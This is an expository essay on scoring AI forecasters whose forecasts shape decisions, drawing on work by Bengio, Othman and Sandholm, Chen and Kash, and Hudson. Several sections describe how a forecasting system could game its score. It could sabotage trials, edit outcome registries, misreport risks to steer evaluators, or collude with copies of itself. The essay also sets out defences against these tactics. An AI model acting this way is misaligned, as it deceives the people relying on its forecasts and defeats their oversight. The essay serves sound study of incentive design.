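### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Another approach is to build a system that, once deployed, doesn't optimize for its score. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a project to develop such a system, called Scientist AI. An early paper from the project, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), acknowledged that even a purely predictive AI might in effect choose among several self-fulfilling prophecies.

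Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more detailed answer. They would train the predictor on a fixed dataset to approximate the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from that data. Nothing that happens after deployment may affect the current training run, and developers may not choose between versions by their live results, which closes off Hudson's route through selection. Later outcomes may be included only as ordinary observations in the data for a new training run.

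The predictor then treats an announcement as one more possible cause. For the bank, it would estimate the probability of a run if the newspaper announced 10%, 60% or 90%. These estimates are ordinary forecasts of an action's effects, and each has a single correct value even when the announcement has several fixed points or none. A separate program, with rules that people can inspect, selects the announcement. It could choose the 10% forecast because a run would harm people. If no fixed point exists, it could announce the number that comes closest to being a fixed point.

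It is better to make this choice in a written rule than inside the predictor, because people can argue about a written rule. But whoever writes the rule will still be deciding whether to encourage a bank run.

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a range. The range must contain the probability that results from announcing it, and the probability that results if readers narrow it to any part and act on that. The system reports the smallest range that meets both conditions. Under a mild assumption about how people react, this range runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated updating would reach from there. If a run had a 20% chance without a forecast, the system would report 10 to 20%, and if it had a 70% chance, 70 to 90%.

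Under this rule the system has nothing to choose, but readers who see a range of 10 to 20% don't learn that a 90% forecast would also come true. Heitzig offers a variant whose range includes every fixed point. Here that range would be 10 to 90%, which gives the depositor almost no information. Heitzig also notes that proper scoring rules are hard to apply to ranges. An evaluator who adopts this remedy therefore loses much of the ability to check the system against outcomes.

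Bengio and colleagues also argue that their training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors with about the same training loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper measures neither R nor C, but it argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards such errors.

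The argument for C is reasonable when applied to deliberate steering. The argument for R covers less than it seems to, because a single bad forecast is enough to cause the harm in the bank example. The paper restricts its claims to harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause, and it excludes honest errors and human misuse. The design is still a set of requirements. Its safety argument doesn't apply to the forecasting systems described earlier, because they start from existing language models and its predictor would not.

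### Acting on the event or on the record

An AI system that can send messages, spend money or run software may be able to influence the event it forecasts. Once it has reported a probability r, its expected Brier score is r² + q(1 − 2r), where q is the event's actual probability and lower scores are better. If it reported 85%, each percentage point it adds to q improves its expected score by 0.007, so it has an incentive to make the event happen, like someone who has bet on a drug and can still affect the trial. If it reported 50%, changing q doesn't affect its expected score. Under the log score, the incentive to change q grows without limit as the report approaches 0 or 100%.

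A system that could settle the outcome would get the best score by reporting either 0% or 100% and then making that forecast come true. Both would score equally well. An honest forecaster with a credence of 70% expects a score of 0.21. A system that reports 0% and gets the trial cancelled scores 0, the best possible score, provided the evaluator counts a cancelled trial as a failure. Stopping a trial is much easier than making a drug work, so the scoring rule usually creates an incentive to do damage.

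Changing the record of an outcome may be even easier than changing the outcome. A scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts of what the evaluator records, which may differ from what happened. If a registry wrongly lists one failed trial in ten as a success, a forecaster that gives a drug a 70% chance of success gets the best expected score by reporting 73%. If the forecaster can edit the registry, it can get the best possible score by reporting 100% and then entering a success.

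The remedies for influence through announced forecasts do little when the system can also affect the outcome in other ways. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the system can affect the world only through its answers and that it cannot manipulate the automatic scoring. Hiding the forecast does not help if the system can still act while the evaluator waits for the result. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the safety of agents built around their predictor.

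The evaluator can keep the system away from the trial and the registry, and can compare the registry with a second record that someone else keeps. It cannot rely on the scores to reveal tampering, because a system that knows far more than its evaluator should get surprisingly good scores even without tampering.

An experiment could help distinguish predicting outcomes from influencing them. After the system has submitted all its forecasts, the evaluator picks half of them at random and cuts off the system's access to anything that could affect those outcomes or their records. If the system is only predicting, it should do about equally well on both halves. If it does clearly better on the half where it kept its access, some of its accuracy comes from what it does after it submits its forecasts.

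## Forecasts that decide which outcomes are observed

An evaluator can avoid part of the trouble with self-defeating forecasts by asking for forecasts conditional on each action it could take. No forecast was right in the example of the regulator who guarantees deposits whenever the forecast probability of a bank run reaches 50%. But the regulator could have asked for the probability of a run with the guarantee and the probability without it. The right answers are 5% and 80%. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that such questions have a single correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. That condition would fail here if depositors also read the forecasts and panicked.

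However, only one of the answers can be tested. Once the regulator guarantees the deposits, it sees whether a run follows but never learns whether one would have happened without the guarantee. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a project manager who asks how likely each of two developers is to finish on time, then hires one. Nobody can score the forecast about the other developer. The manager's decision rule, which turns forecasts into a choice of action, therefore also determines which forecasts the manager can check.

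### A perfect record with false forecasts in it

Suppose a company asks an AI system how likely each of 1,000 projects is to fail. Every project has a 10% risk of failure. The system reports 10% for 800 of them and 40% for the other 200, and the company cancels the 200. About 80 of the remaining 800 (10%) fail, so the system looks perfectly calibrated. The company has cancelled about 180 projects that would have succeeded, but it can't tell this from its records.

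If the company had run all 1,000 projects, about 20 of the 200 would have failed, rather than the 80 implied by the system's forecasts. The expected calibration error would have been 0.06, and luck could not plausibly have explained the gap. But the company didn't run those 200 projects, so its record would be the same if the system had been right and they really had a 40% risk. Even after a million projects handled this way, the company would have no outcomes for forecasts of 40%.

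Misreporting the 200 projects also leaves the system's average Brier score at 0.09, because the company can only score forecasts for the projects it runs. If the system had some other reason to stop those projects, such as an owner with a competing product, the score would not penalize it for misreporting them.

The hidden errors are all overestimates of risk. If the system reports 10% for a project with a 40% risk, the company runs the project and the error shows up in its records. If the system reports 40% for a project with a 10% risk, the company doesn't run the project, so it has no outcome to check the forecast against. Retraining the system on the company's own results will therefore correct underestimates of risk but not overestimates.

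### Loans, bail and unanswered questions

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome, or label. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have returned for trial. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its decisions on very small loans. The company had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved, so it could check the AI's decision to refuse one of those loans but not its decision to approve a loan an officer had refused.

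The evaluator can still put limits on the default rate among applicants the AI would approve. Suppose the AI would approve 600 applicants. Loan officers approved 500 of them, of whom 25 defaulted, and refused the other 100. If all 100 would have repaid, the AI's default rate is 4%, and if none would have, it is 21%. The range is wider when officers refused a larger share of the applicants the AI would approve. For the cancelled projects the range is useless, because the failure rate among the 200 could be anything from 0 to 100%.

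Approved applicants may be a poor guide to how refused applicants with the same income and credit history would have behaved. D'Amour points out that human decision-makers also respond to things nobody records, so two applicants with identical records may differ in ways that matter. The same difficulty arises when a system knows more than its evaluator. If its forecast of 40% rests on something the company cannot see, the company learns little by comparing the cancelled projects with similar-looking ones that it ran.

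A system that chooses which questions to answer also chooses which outcomes it is scored on. Suppose its credence is 90% or 10% on half of a set of questions and 60% or 40% on the rest. If it answers them all honestly, its expected average Brier score is 0.165. If it answers only the easier half, its expected score improves to 0.09 without lying or learning anything. The evaluator can counter this by scoring every refusal as a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, so the system does better by reporting its 60% or 40%. This defence requires that the outcomes still exist, so it cannot be used for a cancelled project.

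### Lying to get an easier question

The system had no reason to lie in the example of the 1,000 projects, but in 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that the scoring rule can create one. Suppose the fund can pay for only one trial, either of a heart drug with a 50% chance of success or of an asthma drug with a 25% chance. It pays for the drug with the higher forecast, then scores that forecast as 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability the system gave to the actual outcome.

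If the system is honest, the fund runs the heart trial, and the system expects a score of 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70. If the system instead reports 20% for the heart drug and 25% for the asthma drug, the fund runs the asthma trial. The system then expects

1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ 0.756.

The lie halves the fund's chance of success, but the system's record looks perfectly calibrated, because drugs that get a forecast of 25% and go to trial do succeed 25% of the time. Boeken and colleagues analyze the same case with the Brier score, which the lie improves from 0.25 to about 0.19. In their terms, the system's report is observationally correct (right about the action taken) but not counterfactually correct (right about the other actions). They compare the system to a traffic forecaster who falsely predicts a terrible jam on a road where jams are hard to predict. The drivers all take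 another road, where the forecaster's predictions are reliable, and nobody finds out that the first road would have been clear.

The system gains by misreporting because the log and Brier scores reward a predictable failure as much as a predictable success. Under the Brier score, a system expects a penalty of 0.09 from a drug with a 90% chance of success and 0.0475 from one with a 5% chance. It would do best to report 4% for the better drug and so send the fund to the worse one.

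This lie raises the system's expected score only when some option is more likely to fail than the best option is to succeed. If every drug has a better-than-even chance of success, the best one also has the most predictable outcome, so the system has no reason to steer the fund away from it. The problem is worst when every drug will probably fail, because the system then gets its best expected score by getting the fund to choose the drug most likely to fail.

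Under some decision rules, the system gains by lying even about the option the evaluator takes. Suppose a hospital uses a treatment that works half the time and will switch to a new one only if the system forecasts at least a 99% chance that the new one will work. The real chance is 97%. If the system reports 97%, the hospital keeps the old treatment and the system's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it reports 99%, the hospital switches and the expected score is about 0.03, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents such lies under every decision rule.

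### Why some forecasts must go unrewarded

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule makes it strictly best to report honestly about every option when the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the same forecasts always lead to the same choice.

Suppose two systems both give the heart drug a 50% chance, but one gives the asthma drug 25% and the other gives it 10%. The fund runs the heart trial in either case, so any given report that leads to that trial has the same expected score for both systems. Honesty is strictly best for the system at 25% only if the report "50% and 25%" has a higher expected score than "50% and 10%", and strictly best for the system at 10% only if it has a lower one. Honesty therefore cannot be strictly best for both systems, even if the score for the heart drug depends on what each system said about the asthma drug.

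No decision rule can avoid such pairs of reports. If each drug's forecast can be 30%, 50% or 70%, there are nine possible reports. To avoid the contradiction, the fund must never choose the same drug after two different reports that give that drug the same forecast. It could then choose the heart drug after at most three reports, one for each possible forecast, and likewise the asthma drug after at most three. That leaves at least three reports after which it could choose neither drug.

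Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extend the result to many randomized decision rules that still rule some options out. The argument fails if every option has some chance of being selected, because the system can then never be sure that a forecast will go untested.

Under this theorem, the system is indifferent about the asthma drug, so it might still tell the truth. Othman and Sandholm's other theorem concerns scoring rules that give the system a reason to lie. A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats success and failure alike, so that a forecast of 80% gets the same score when the drug works as a forecast of 20% gets when it fails. The Brier, log and spherical scores are all symmetric. Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric rule can ensure an honest forecast for the best option when the fund takes the option with the highest forecast.

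For the proof, let h(p) be the score an honest system expects when the fund takes an option with a chance p of success, with higher scores better. Symmetry makes h(80%) equal to h(20%), so the system has no reason to prefer that the fund choose an 80% drug over a 20% one. If honesty about the chosen option is strictly best, h must be strictly convex. A symmetric, strictly convex curve is lowest at 50%, so the system prefers that the fund choose a 25% drug over a 50% one.

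### A scoring rule that favours success

The way out is to make h rise with p, so that the system expects more from better options. Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule does this. If r is the forecast for the option that the fund takes, the system scores 2r − r² when the option succeeds and −r² when it fails. With a credence of p, it expects

p(2r − r²) − (1 − p)r² = p² − (r − p)².

This is the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus a bonus of 1 for success. Damani and colleagues use the same formula as the reward for training a model to state its confidence, with a right answer counting as success. Here the bonus stops the system from steering the fund towards an option that is sure to fail.

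| Forecasts for heart and asthma drugs | Trial the fund runs | Log-based score | Brier score (lower is better) | Asymmetric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | heart | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% and 25% | asthma | 0.756 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Under the asymmetric rule, the system's expected score is at most p² for the best option. It reaches that maximum only if the fund takes the best option and the system's forecast for it is honest, so the rule secures both a good choice and an honest forecast for the action taken. Chen and Kash call such a rule quasi-strictly proper. They also correct the original definition, which overlooked ties. If both drugs have a 50% chance, a system can report 40% for one of them without lowering its expected score, because the fund takes the other.

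The rule does not ensure honest forecasts for the options that the fund rejects. The system could report 49% or 0% for the asthma drug and expect the same score as if it had reported 25%. The fund learns that the heart drug has a 50% chance and is the better bet, but not by how much. If the fund later finds money for another trial, it cannot rely on its existing forecast for the asthma drug. If the options have different costs or benefits that the fund knows in advance, it can rank them by expected value, using a matching rule from Chen and Kash.

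They also show how to build such a rule whenever the evaluator picks the option with the highest value of some strictly convex function of its forecast. If the evaluator wants the option with the highest chance of success, that function can be p². The method doesn't work for some sensible aims, such as a laboratory's wish to run the experiment whose chance of success is closest to 50%. The system's expected score would then have to peak at 50% and fall on both sides, which is impossible for a convex function.

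Another drawback is that the score no longer measures accuracy alone. A perfect forecaster whose best option has a 20% chance has an expected score of 0.04, while one that reports 100% for an option with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.60, despite being 20 points too high. An evaluator can use the rule to reward a system, but should compare systems by their Brier scores, and only on the same decisions.

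A system scored with the Brier score may gain by sabotaging a trial it expects to fail. As a side effect, the asymmetric rule's bonus for success removes this incentive. Once the system has reported r, each percentage point it adds to the chance of success raises its expected score by 0.02r, so it never gains by making success less likely. However, it does have a reason to record a failed trial as a success.

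Evaluators can easily break the guarantee by accident if they score a system by its improvement on someone else's forecast. This common practice is harmless when the system cannot influence the comparison, but here the system's report decides which of the other person's forecasts counts. Chen and Kash repeat an example from Othman and Sandholm that fits this case. Suppose a human expert gives the heart drug 80% and the asthma drug 30%, while the system's credences are 80% and 75%. If the system is honest, the fund runs the heart trial, and the system gains nothing because its forecast matches the expert's. If it reports 81% for the asthma drug, the fund runs that trial instead, and the system expects to beat the expert by about 0.20. The fund then ends up with the worse drug because the expert was more mistaken about it.

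### What happens if we do it, and what doing it causes

All these results assume that the fund's choice depends only on the forecasts. In practice, evaluators also act on their own knowledge, and then even an honest and accurate conditional forecast can mislead them.

Suppose the fund can send a monitor to check how a trial's staff are running it. Half the trials are troubled and half are sound, and a monitor raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points in both kinds. The fund sends monitors to 80% of the troubled trials and 10% of the sound ones.

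| Chance of success | Without a monitor | With a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Troubled trials | 20% | 30% |
| Sound trials | 70% | 80% |
| All trials, if the fund treated them all alike | 45% | 55% |
| Trials where the fund actually makes this choice | 61% | 36% |

If the fund asks how likely a trial is to succeed with a monitor and without one, a system that doesn't know which trials are troubled should answer 36% and 61%. Those are the frequencies the fund will later observe, and every proper scoring rule rewards them. But a fund that took the difference between them as the effect of monitoring would stop sending monitors, and its success rate would fall from 49.5% to 45%.

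The last row of the table gives conditional probabilities, P(success | monitor). The row above it gives causal probabilities, P(success | do(monitor)), which describe what would happen if the fund sent monitors regardless of the state of the trial. The two differ because the fund is more likely to send a monitor to a troubled trial, and troubled trials are more likely to fail. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* identifies this as the same confounding that epidemiologists find in studies of disease. Alexander gives a political example in which a bad economy helps the Democrats win an election and then continues after it. A forecaster would rightly expect a worse economy if the Democrats win, even if electing them does no harm.

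The choice can also reveal something about the person who makes it. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines that Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, may have come to hate its chief executive, Elon Musk. Firing Musk might slightly help the company, but it would also suggest that Denholm does hate him and may go on to damage Tesla. Forecasters could therefore expect a lower share price if Musk is fired.

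Dynomight criticises futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by betting on their results. Bets on a policy are cancelled if it isn't adopted. Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the bets alone determine the choice, and illustrates this with two coins. One lands heads 60% of the time. The other is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 for heads, and the organiser will flip the coin whose contract has the higher price.

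If traders find out what the trick coin does before the market closes, a contract on it is worth buying even at 90 cents, because either the coin always lands heads and the contract pays $1, or the organiser flips the other coin and the buyer gets a refund. A user of the betting site Manifold set up this market, and according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the trick coin's price rose to about 90%. That was a reasonable conditional forecast, since the organiser would hardly ever flip the trick coin unless it always landed heads, but it was wrong as advice to someone who had to choose a coin at that moment.

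Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the prices mislead but attributes this to new information arriving after people set the prices and before someone decides. Hanson's remedy is to decide right after the forecasts and to let people who know what the decision-maker knows take part. If the date of the decision is uncertain, Hanson would add waiting as an option. In the coin example, waiting has an 84% chance of heads, because the organiser can flip the trick coin if it turns out to be good and the ordinary coin if it doesn't. The Manifold article objects that the experiment is artificial, since real policies rarely come with exact odds or a scheduled revelation. That is fair, but new information often arrives before a decision. The fund's board, for example, may meet a month after it receives the forecasts and have new trial data by then.

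Hanson's remedy suits an evaluator with a single AI system fairly well. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* lists four conditions under which the company says its system's forecasts are causal: one person decides, the system has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to undo. When these hold together, the choice reveals little that the system didn't already know when it made the forecast. Full context is the hardest to provide. The fund may know far less than the system about pharmacology, but it knows more about its own reasons, which the system would otherwise have to guess from the choice.

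The evaluator can also get the causal answer by asking for separate forecasts under each background condition. If the fund asks about troubled and sound trials separately, the system should answer 20% without a monitor and 30% with one for troubled trials, and 70% and 80% for sound ones. Averaging these in proportion to how common each kind of trial is gives 45% without a monitor and 55% with one, so the monitor's real effect is 10 percentage points. Alexander reports that experts suggested this approach for AI forecasters. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people but feasible for an AI. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method fails if the list of conditions leaves out an important common cause, and an evaluator who knows less than the system may not notice the omission.

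ForecastBench-Sim, a benchmark by Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), avoids this difficulty by using the strategy game Freeciv. Forecasters read a report on the state of a game, and the researchers can score their predictions for versions of that game with and without a particular change.

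## Restoring honest forecasts about options not taken

### Giving every option a chance

A company that cancelled 200 projects because an AI system gave each a 40% risk of failure can still test those forecasts by running some of the projects anyway, chosen at random. Suppose it runs ten. If the risk really is 40%, the chance that at most one fails is only 4.6%. If the risk is 10%, as in the earlier example, the chance is 74%. Running twenty projects gives a better test, because the chance of three or fewer failures is 1.6% if the risk is 40% and 87% if it is 10%.

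This test exposes false forecasts after the system has made them. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how to remove the incentive to make them. The evaluator gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the score for the chosen option by that option's chance.

The fund can pay for only one trial, either of a heart drug with a 50% chance of success or of an asthma drug with a 25% chance. It now picks the drug with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other drug one time in ten. The table shows the system's expected Brier score, where lower is better.

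| Forecasts for heart and asthma drugs | Ordinary score | Score divided by the chance of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | 0.244 | 0.438 |
| 20% and 25% | 0.203 | 0.528 |

Randomising alone doesn't help, since the lie still improves the ordinary score. The division makes the lie costly. If the fund runs drug a's trial with probability qₐ, the system's credence is pₐ and its report is rₐ, the expected score is

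Σₐ qₐ × (1/qₐ) × [(rₐ − pₐ)² + pₐ(1 − pₐ)] = Σₐ [(rₐ − pₐ)² + pₐ(1 − pₐ)].

The system's reports can influence the probabilities qₐ, but these cancel out of its expected score. That score is the same as if the fund ran both trials, so the system does best by reporting honestly on both. A false forecast of 20% makes the heart trial unlikely to run, but if it does run, the penalty for that forecast is multiplied by ten.

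Each of the company's 200 projects has a 1 in 20 chance of going ahead, so the company multiplies the penalty for each of the ten it runs by 20. A false forecast of 40% then adds 0.09 to the expected penalty for each of the 200 projects. An evaluator who scores a random sample of questions uses similar arithmetic, but that draw only decides which outcomes someone looks up, while the company's draw decides which projects it runs.

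The method also works in a market where experts revise a public forecast in turn and each earns the improvement over the previous one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the market forecast is a 2/3 chance that solar power makes a profit and a 2/5 chance that wind power does. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing, because the expert has not improved the wind forecast. By claiming that wind has no chance, the expert gets the company to invest in solar and expects to earn 2/9. Once the company randomises its choice and divides the scores, the honest correction about solar earns 2/9 on average and the false claim about wind loses 0.32 on average.

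Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market needs this kind of randomising. With a single expert, the evaluator can rule options out after certain reports, but only if there are other reports, arbitrarily close to those, after which every option has some chance of being chosen. They doubt that this exception is useful. The evaluator can still make a bad option's chance as small as it likes, provided it stays above zero, and can set the chances after reading the forecasts, as long as the forecasters know that every option will have some chance.

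The drawback is that the fund sometimes runs the worse trial. With a one-in-ten chance of doing so, its average success rate falls from 50% to 47.5%. A smaller chance reduces the success rate less but makes the score much noisier. Suppose the fund has a one-in-a-hundred chance of running the asthma trial. Over 100 such decisions, there is a 37% chance that it never runs one and so has no results to score the asthma forecasts against. If it runs one, that trial adds about 6 or 56 points to the total penalty, depending on the result, while all the heart trials together add about 25. The fund would need roughly 170 times as many decisions to score the asthma forecasts as precisely as it could by running every asthma trial.

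Some options, such as withholding care from a dying patient or letting a bank collapse, are too dangerous to try even once just to check a forecast. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to take bad options may not be credible. Suppose the fund announces a 5% chance of running a trial but would go through with it only one time in ten when the draw required it. The incentive to forecast that trial honestly is then a tenth as strong as intended, and it disappears if the system expects the fund always to back out. Hudson adds that the scoring rule divides by the exact probabilities with which people choose, and people may not know them.

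Randomising therefore suits evaluators who make many small decisions. A lender can approve a few of the applicants it would normally refuse and absorb the losses.

### Paying for results

An evaluator who won't risk taking bad options can give up on forecasts about them and ask only for the best option. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, knowing that the evaluator will follow the recommendation. The simplest way to get an honest recommendation is to pay the expert in proportion to the evaluator's utility, a measure of how good the outcome is for the evaluator. For example, an adviser who owns 1% of a firm wants to recommend whatever is best for the firm.

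The system has no reason to forecast accurately when it is given a fixed share, but it does when it can buy shares at a rising price. Suppose a share pays $1 if the recommended drug works. The fund offers the system up to one share in tiny pieces, at a price that rises steadily from zero to $1 per share. If the system recommends the heart drug, which it thinks has a 50% chance of working, it buys until the price reaches 50 cents. It then owns half a share, which cost 12.5 cents and should return 25 cents on average, for an expected profit of 12.5 cents. If it recommends the asthma drug, to which it gives a 25% chance, it buys a quarter of a share and expects a profit of only about 3 cents. The system therefore recommends the heart drug, and the size of its purchase reveals its 50% credence. Doubling all the payments gives the asymmetric rule that Othman and Sandholm proposed for the same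 problem.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some edge cases, every scoring rule that gets the expert to recommend the best option amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in this way. If there are several experts, none of them may sell shares short, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend an option that is likely to fail.

This method loses a lot of information. The fund learns nothing about the rejected drugs except that the system thinks they are no better. It may not learn much about the chosen one either, if the trial can end in more than two ways. Consider two trials with the same expected return of $50 million:

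| Return | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 81% |
| $50 million | 90% | 10% |
| $500 million | 1% | 9% |

The fund would want to know which of these two trials it was paying for. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule can both guarantee the best recommendation and penalise the system for describing one trial as the other.

To see why, suppose that a rule gave the system a higher expected score for the first trial because its outcome is easier to predict. If the second trial then became very slightly more valuable, the system would still expect a higher score from the first and would recommend the worse trial. The rule must therefore give the same expected score to options of equal expected value, so it cannot also reward accuracy about the spread of outcomes. The ordinary Brier score violates this requirement. Under its original form, adjusted so that higher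 is better, an honest expert expects a score of 0.1 for an option with ten equally likely outcomes and a score of 1 for an option certain to end in ruin.

Boeken and colleagues recover the full forecast for the chosen option in one special case. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the evaluator knows that any two options differ in expected utility by more than Δ, it can reward the system with the utility plus a proper score scaled to lie between 0 and Δ. The accuracy bonus is then never large enough to justify recommending a worse option. The method can fail if the evaluator overestimates the gap. Suppose it sets Δ at 0.1, the best option has an expected utility of 0.50 and ten equally likely outcomes, and another option has a certain outcome worth 0.47. With a bonus based on the Brier score, the system's expected reward is 0.555 for the better option and 0.57 for the worse one.

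Rewarding the system for results also requires the evaluator to put a number on everything it cares about. If the fund rewards the system for each drug that beats placebo, the system does best to recommend minor variations on proven drugs, even if the fund's aim is to treat a disease that has no treatment. Hudson points out that writing down one's values in full is notoriously hard, and that some outcomes could change what the evaluator wants or its ability to report it. For example, a company that bases rewards on its managers' satisfaction encourages actions that keep the managers from noticing problems.

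### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy doesn't require the evaluator to tell the forecasters which outcomes are good or to take any bad options. Two or more systems forecast the result of every option, and each system's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. The scores always add up to zero. With two systems and the Brier score, if the chosen option has a chance p of success, the first system expects to beat the second by

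[(r₂ − p)² + p(1 − p)] − [(r₁ − p)² + p(1 − p)] = (r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)².

The p(1 − p) term that made a predictable failure attractive to a single forecaster cancels out. Steering the fund towards an easier question helps both systems equally, so neither gains an advantage.

The fund also needs a suitable decision rule. It takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each drug, then runs the trial of the drug with the highest such forecast. Hudson proves that if both systems know the true chances, then in every equilibrium (every pair of reports that neither system can improve on by changing its own) the fund picks the best drug and both systems are honest about that drug.

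The proof first shows that each system expects a score of zero in equilibrium. A system that expected less could copy its rival and get zero, and because the scores add up to zero, neither system can expect more unless the other expects less. It is then enough to show that any harmful lie would give one of the systems a chance to score above zero.

Suppose one system overstates the asthma drug at 60%, so the fund runs that trial. The rival can report the true 25% without changing the decision, because the fund uses the higher forecast. The rival then expects to win by (0.60 − 0.25)² = 0.1225, so the overstatement cannot be part of an equilibrium. Now suppose both systems understate the heart drug at 20% and report 25% for the asthma drug. If either one switches to an honest 50% for the heart drug, the fund runs the heart trial instead. The system that switched then expects to win by (0.50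 − 0.20)² = 0.09, so the understatement cannot be part of an equilibrium either.

Hudson gives the example of an intensive-care unit where a certain kind of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A single system scored for accuracy does better if these patients go without extra care, because its expected Brier score is then 0.09 instead of 0.16. It can cause this by falsely reporting that extra care would raise the risk of death to 91%. If a rival system reports the true 20%, the hospital provides the care, and the dishonest system's expected score is about 0.5 worse than its rival's.

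The systems can still misreport the chances of rejected drugs, but only within limits. If one system's forecast for a rejected drug is too far off, its rival can exaggerate that drug's chances just enough to get it chosen, and win by being less wrong. Under the Brier score with two systems, the error can be no larger than the gap between that drug's true chance and the best drug's. If the best drug has a 50% chance, a rejected drug with a 45% chance must get a forecast between 40% and 50%, while one with a 25% chance could get anything from 0 to 50%. The forecasts are most reliable for close contenders, which are the ones the fund most needs if it later finds money for a second trial.

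An evaluator can get honest forecasts for more of the rejected options by combining competition with randomising. It can randomise over only the options it would be willing to try if it knew the truth, which excludes catastrophic ones. Hudson proves that honesty is then strictly best for every option that has a chance of selection. Under another rule, the evaluator would always choose an option on which the systems disagree, and take the best option only if they agree about everything. This would make honesty strictly best for all options, but forecasters rarely agree exactly in practice, and a tiny disagreement about a terrible option could make the evaluator choose it.

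Taking the more favourable forecast for each drug also has a drawback. If the systems make honest mistakes, the rule favours whichever drug one of them has overestimated most. Averaging the two forecasts reduces this problem, and Hudson shows that it preserves the result for two systems, provided the evaluator's preferences follow the usual rules of expected utility. With three or more systems, one honest system may not be able to move the average far enough.

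Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can ensure both the best choice and an honest forecast for it.

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated evaluator with random preferences chose among the actions, favouring those with better forecasts. The training directly accounted for how each forecast would change the evaluator's choice, which made manipulation easy to learn.

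With ordinary training, the model's forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate because it steered the evaluator towards predictable actions. Its average accuracy over all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, and the evaluator's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the evaluator's utility kept rising.

In these experiments, the model competed against itself. In one version, its rival was an exact copy, so the difference in scores was zero for every action. The model therefore gained nothing by influencing the choice and could improve only by becoming more accurate. In the other version, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different forecasts. Hudson also started from a model that had already learned to manipulate the evaluator. Training with the two differing forecasts removed this behaviour faster and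 more completely than training that only stopped rewarding influence.

These results are good evidence that the incentive works during training, at least in a simple world. They don't test either of the assumptions most likely to fail in practice, which are that the forecasters know the same things and that they don't cooperate against the evaluator.

The proof also holds if the systems share the same mistaken beliefs, since each maximises the score it expects. But it can fail if one system knows more than the other. Each is scored by how much it improves on its rival, so the better-informed system can gain by steering the fund towards the option its rival is most wrong about, as in the earlier example with the human expert.

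Two copies of one model solve this problem because they know the same things, but they may not satisfy the other assumption. The proof holds the rival's report fixed when checking whether a system could gain by changing its own. A system that expects its copy to reason exactly as it does may conclude that their reports will always match. It then expects a score of zero whatever it says and has no reason to be honest. A developer who trains or selects the copies for their combined score also removes the incentive for honesty, because that score is always zero.

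The copies may also share an interest in the decision. If both would prefer the fund not to run the heart trial, they can report 20% and 25%, and each will still score zero. Either could gain 0.09 by changing its report, but copies with the same aim may not want to. Hudson shows that cooperation can sometimes help the evaluator. When the evaluator averages three or more forecasts, the other systems can act together to outvote a dishonest one and gain from its error. That result covers groups that cooperate to improve their scores, not groups that want to influence the decision for some other reason.

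The fund would probably do best to use systems from different developers and give them the same evidence. The systems would then be less likely to cooperate, and neither would have more documents than the other, although one might still understand them better.

### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues remove the reward for predictability without using a rival. They start from conditional questions they call forecast-invariant, meaning that the right answers don't depend on the forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, forecasts global temperatures for several possible levels of emissions. Governments may cut emissions after reading the forecasts, but the forecast for any given level should still hold.

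If the forecast can also affect the outcome by a route the condition doesn't block, people could react in a way that makes every forecast wrong.

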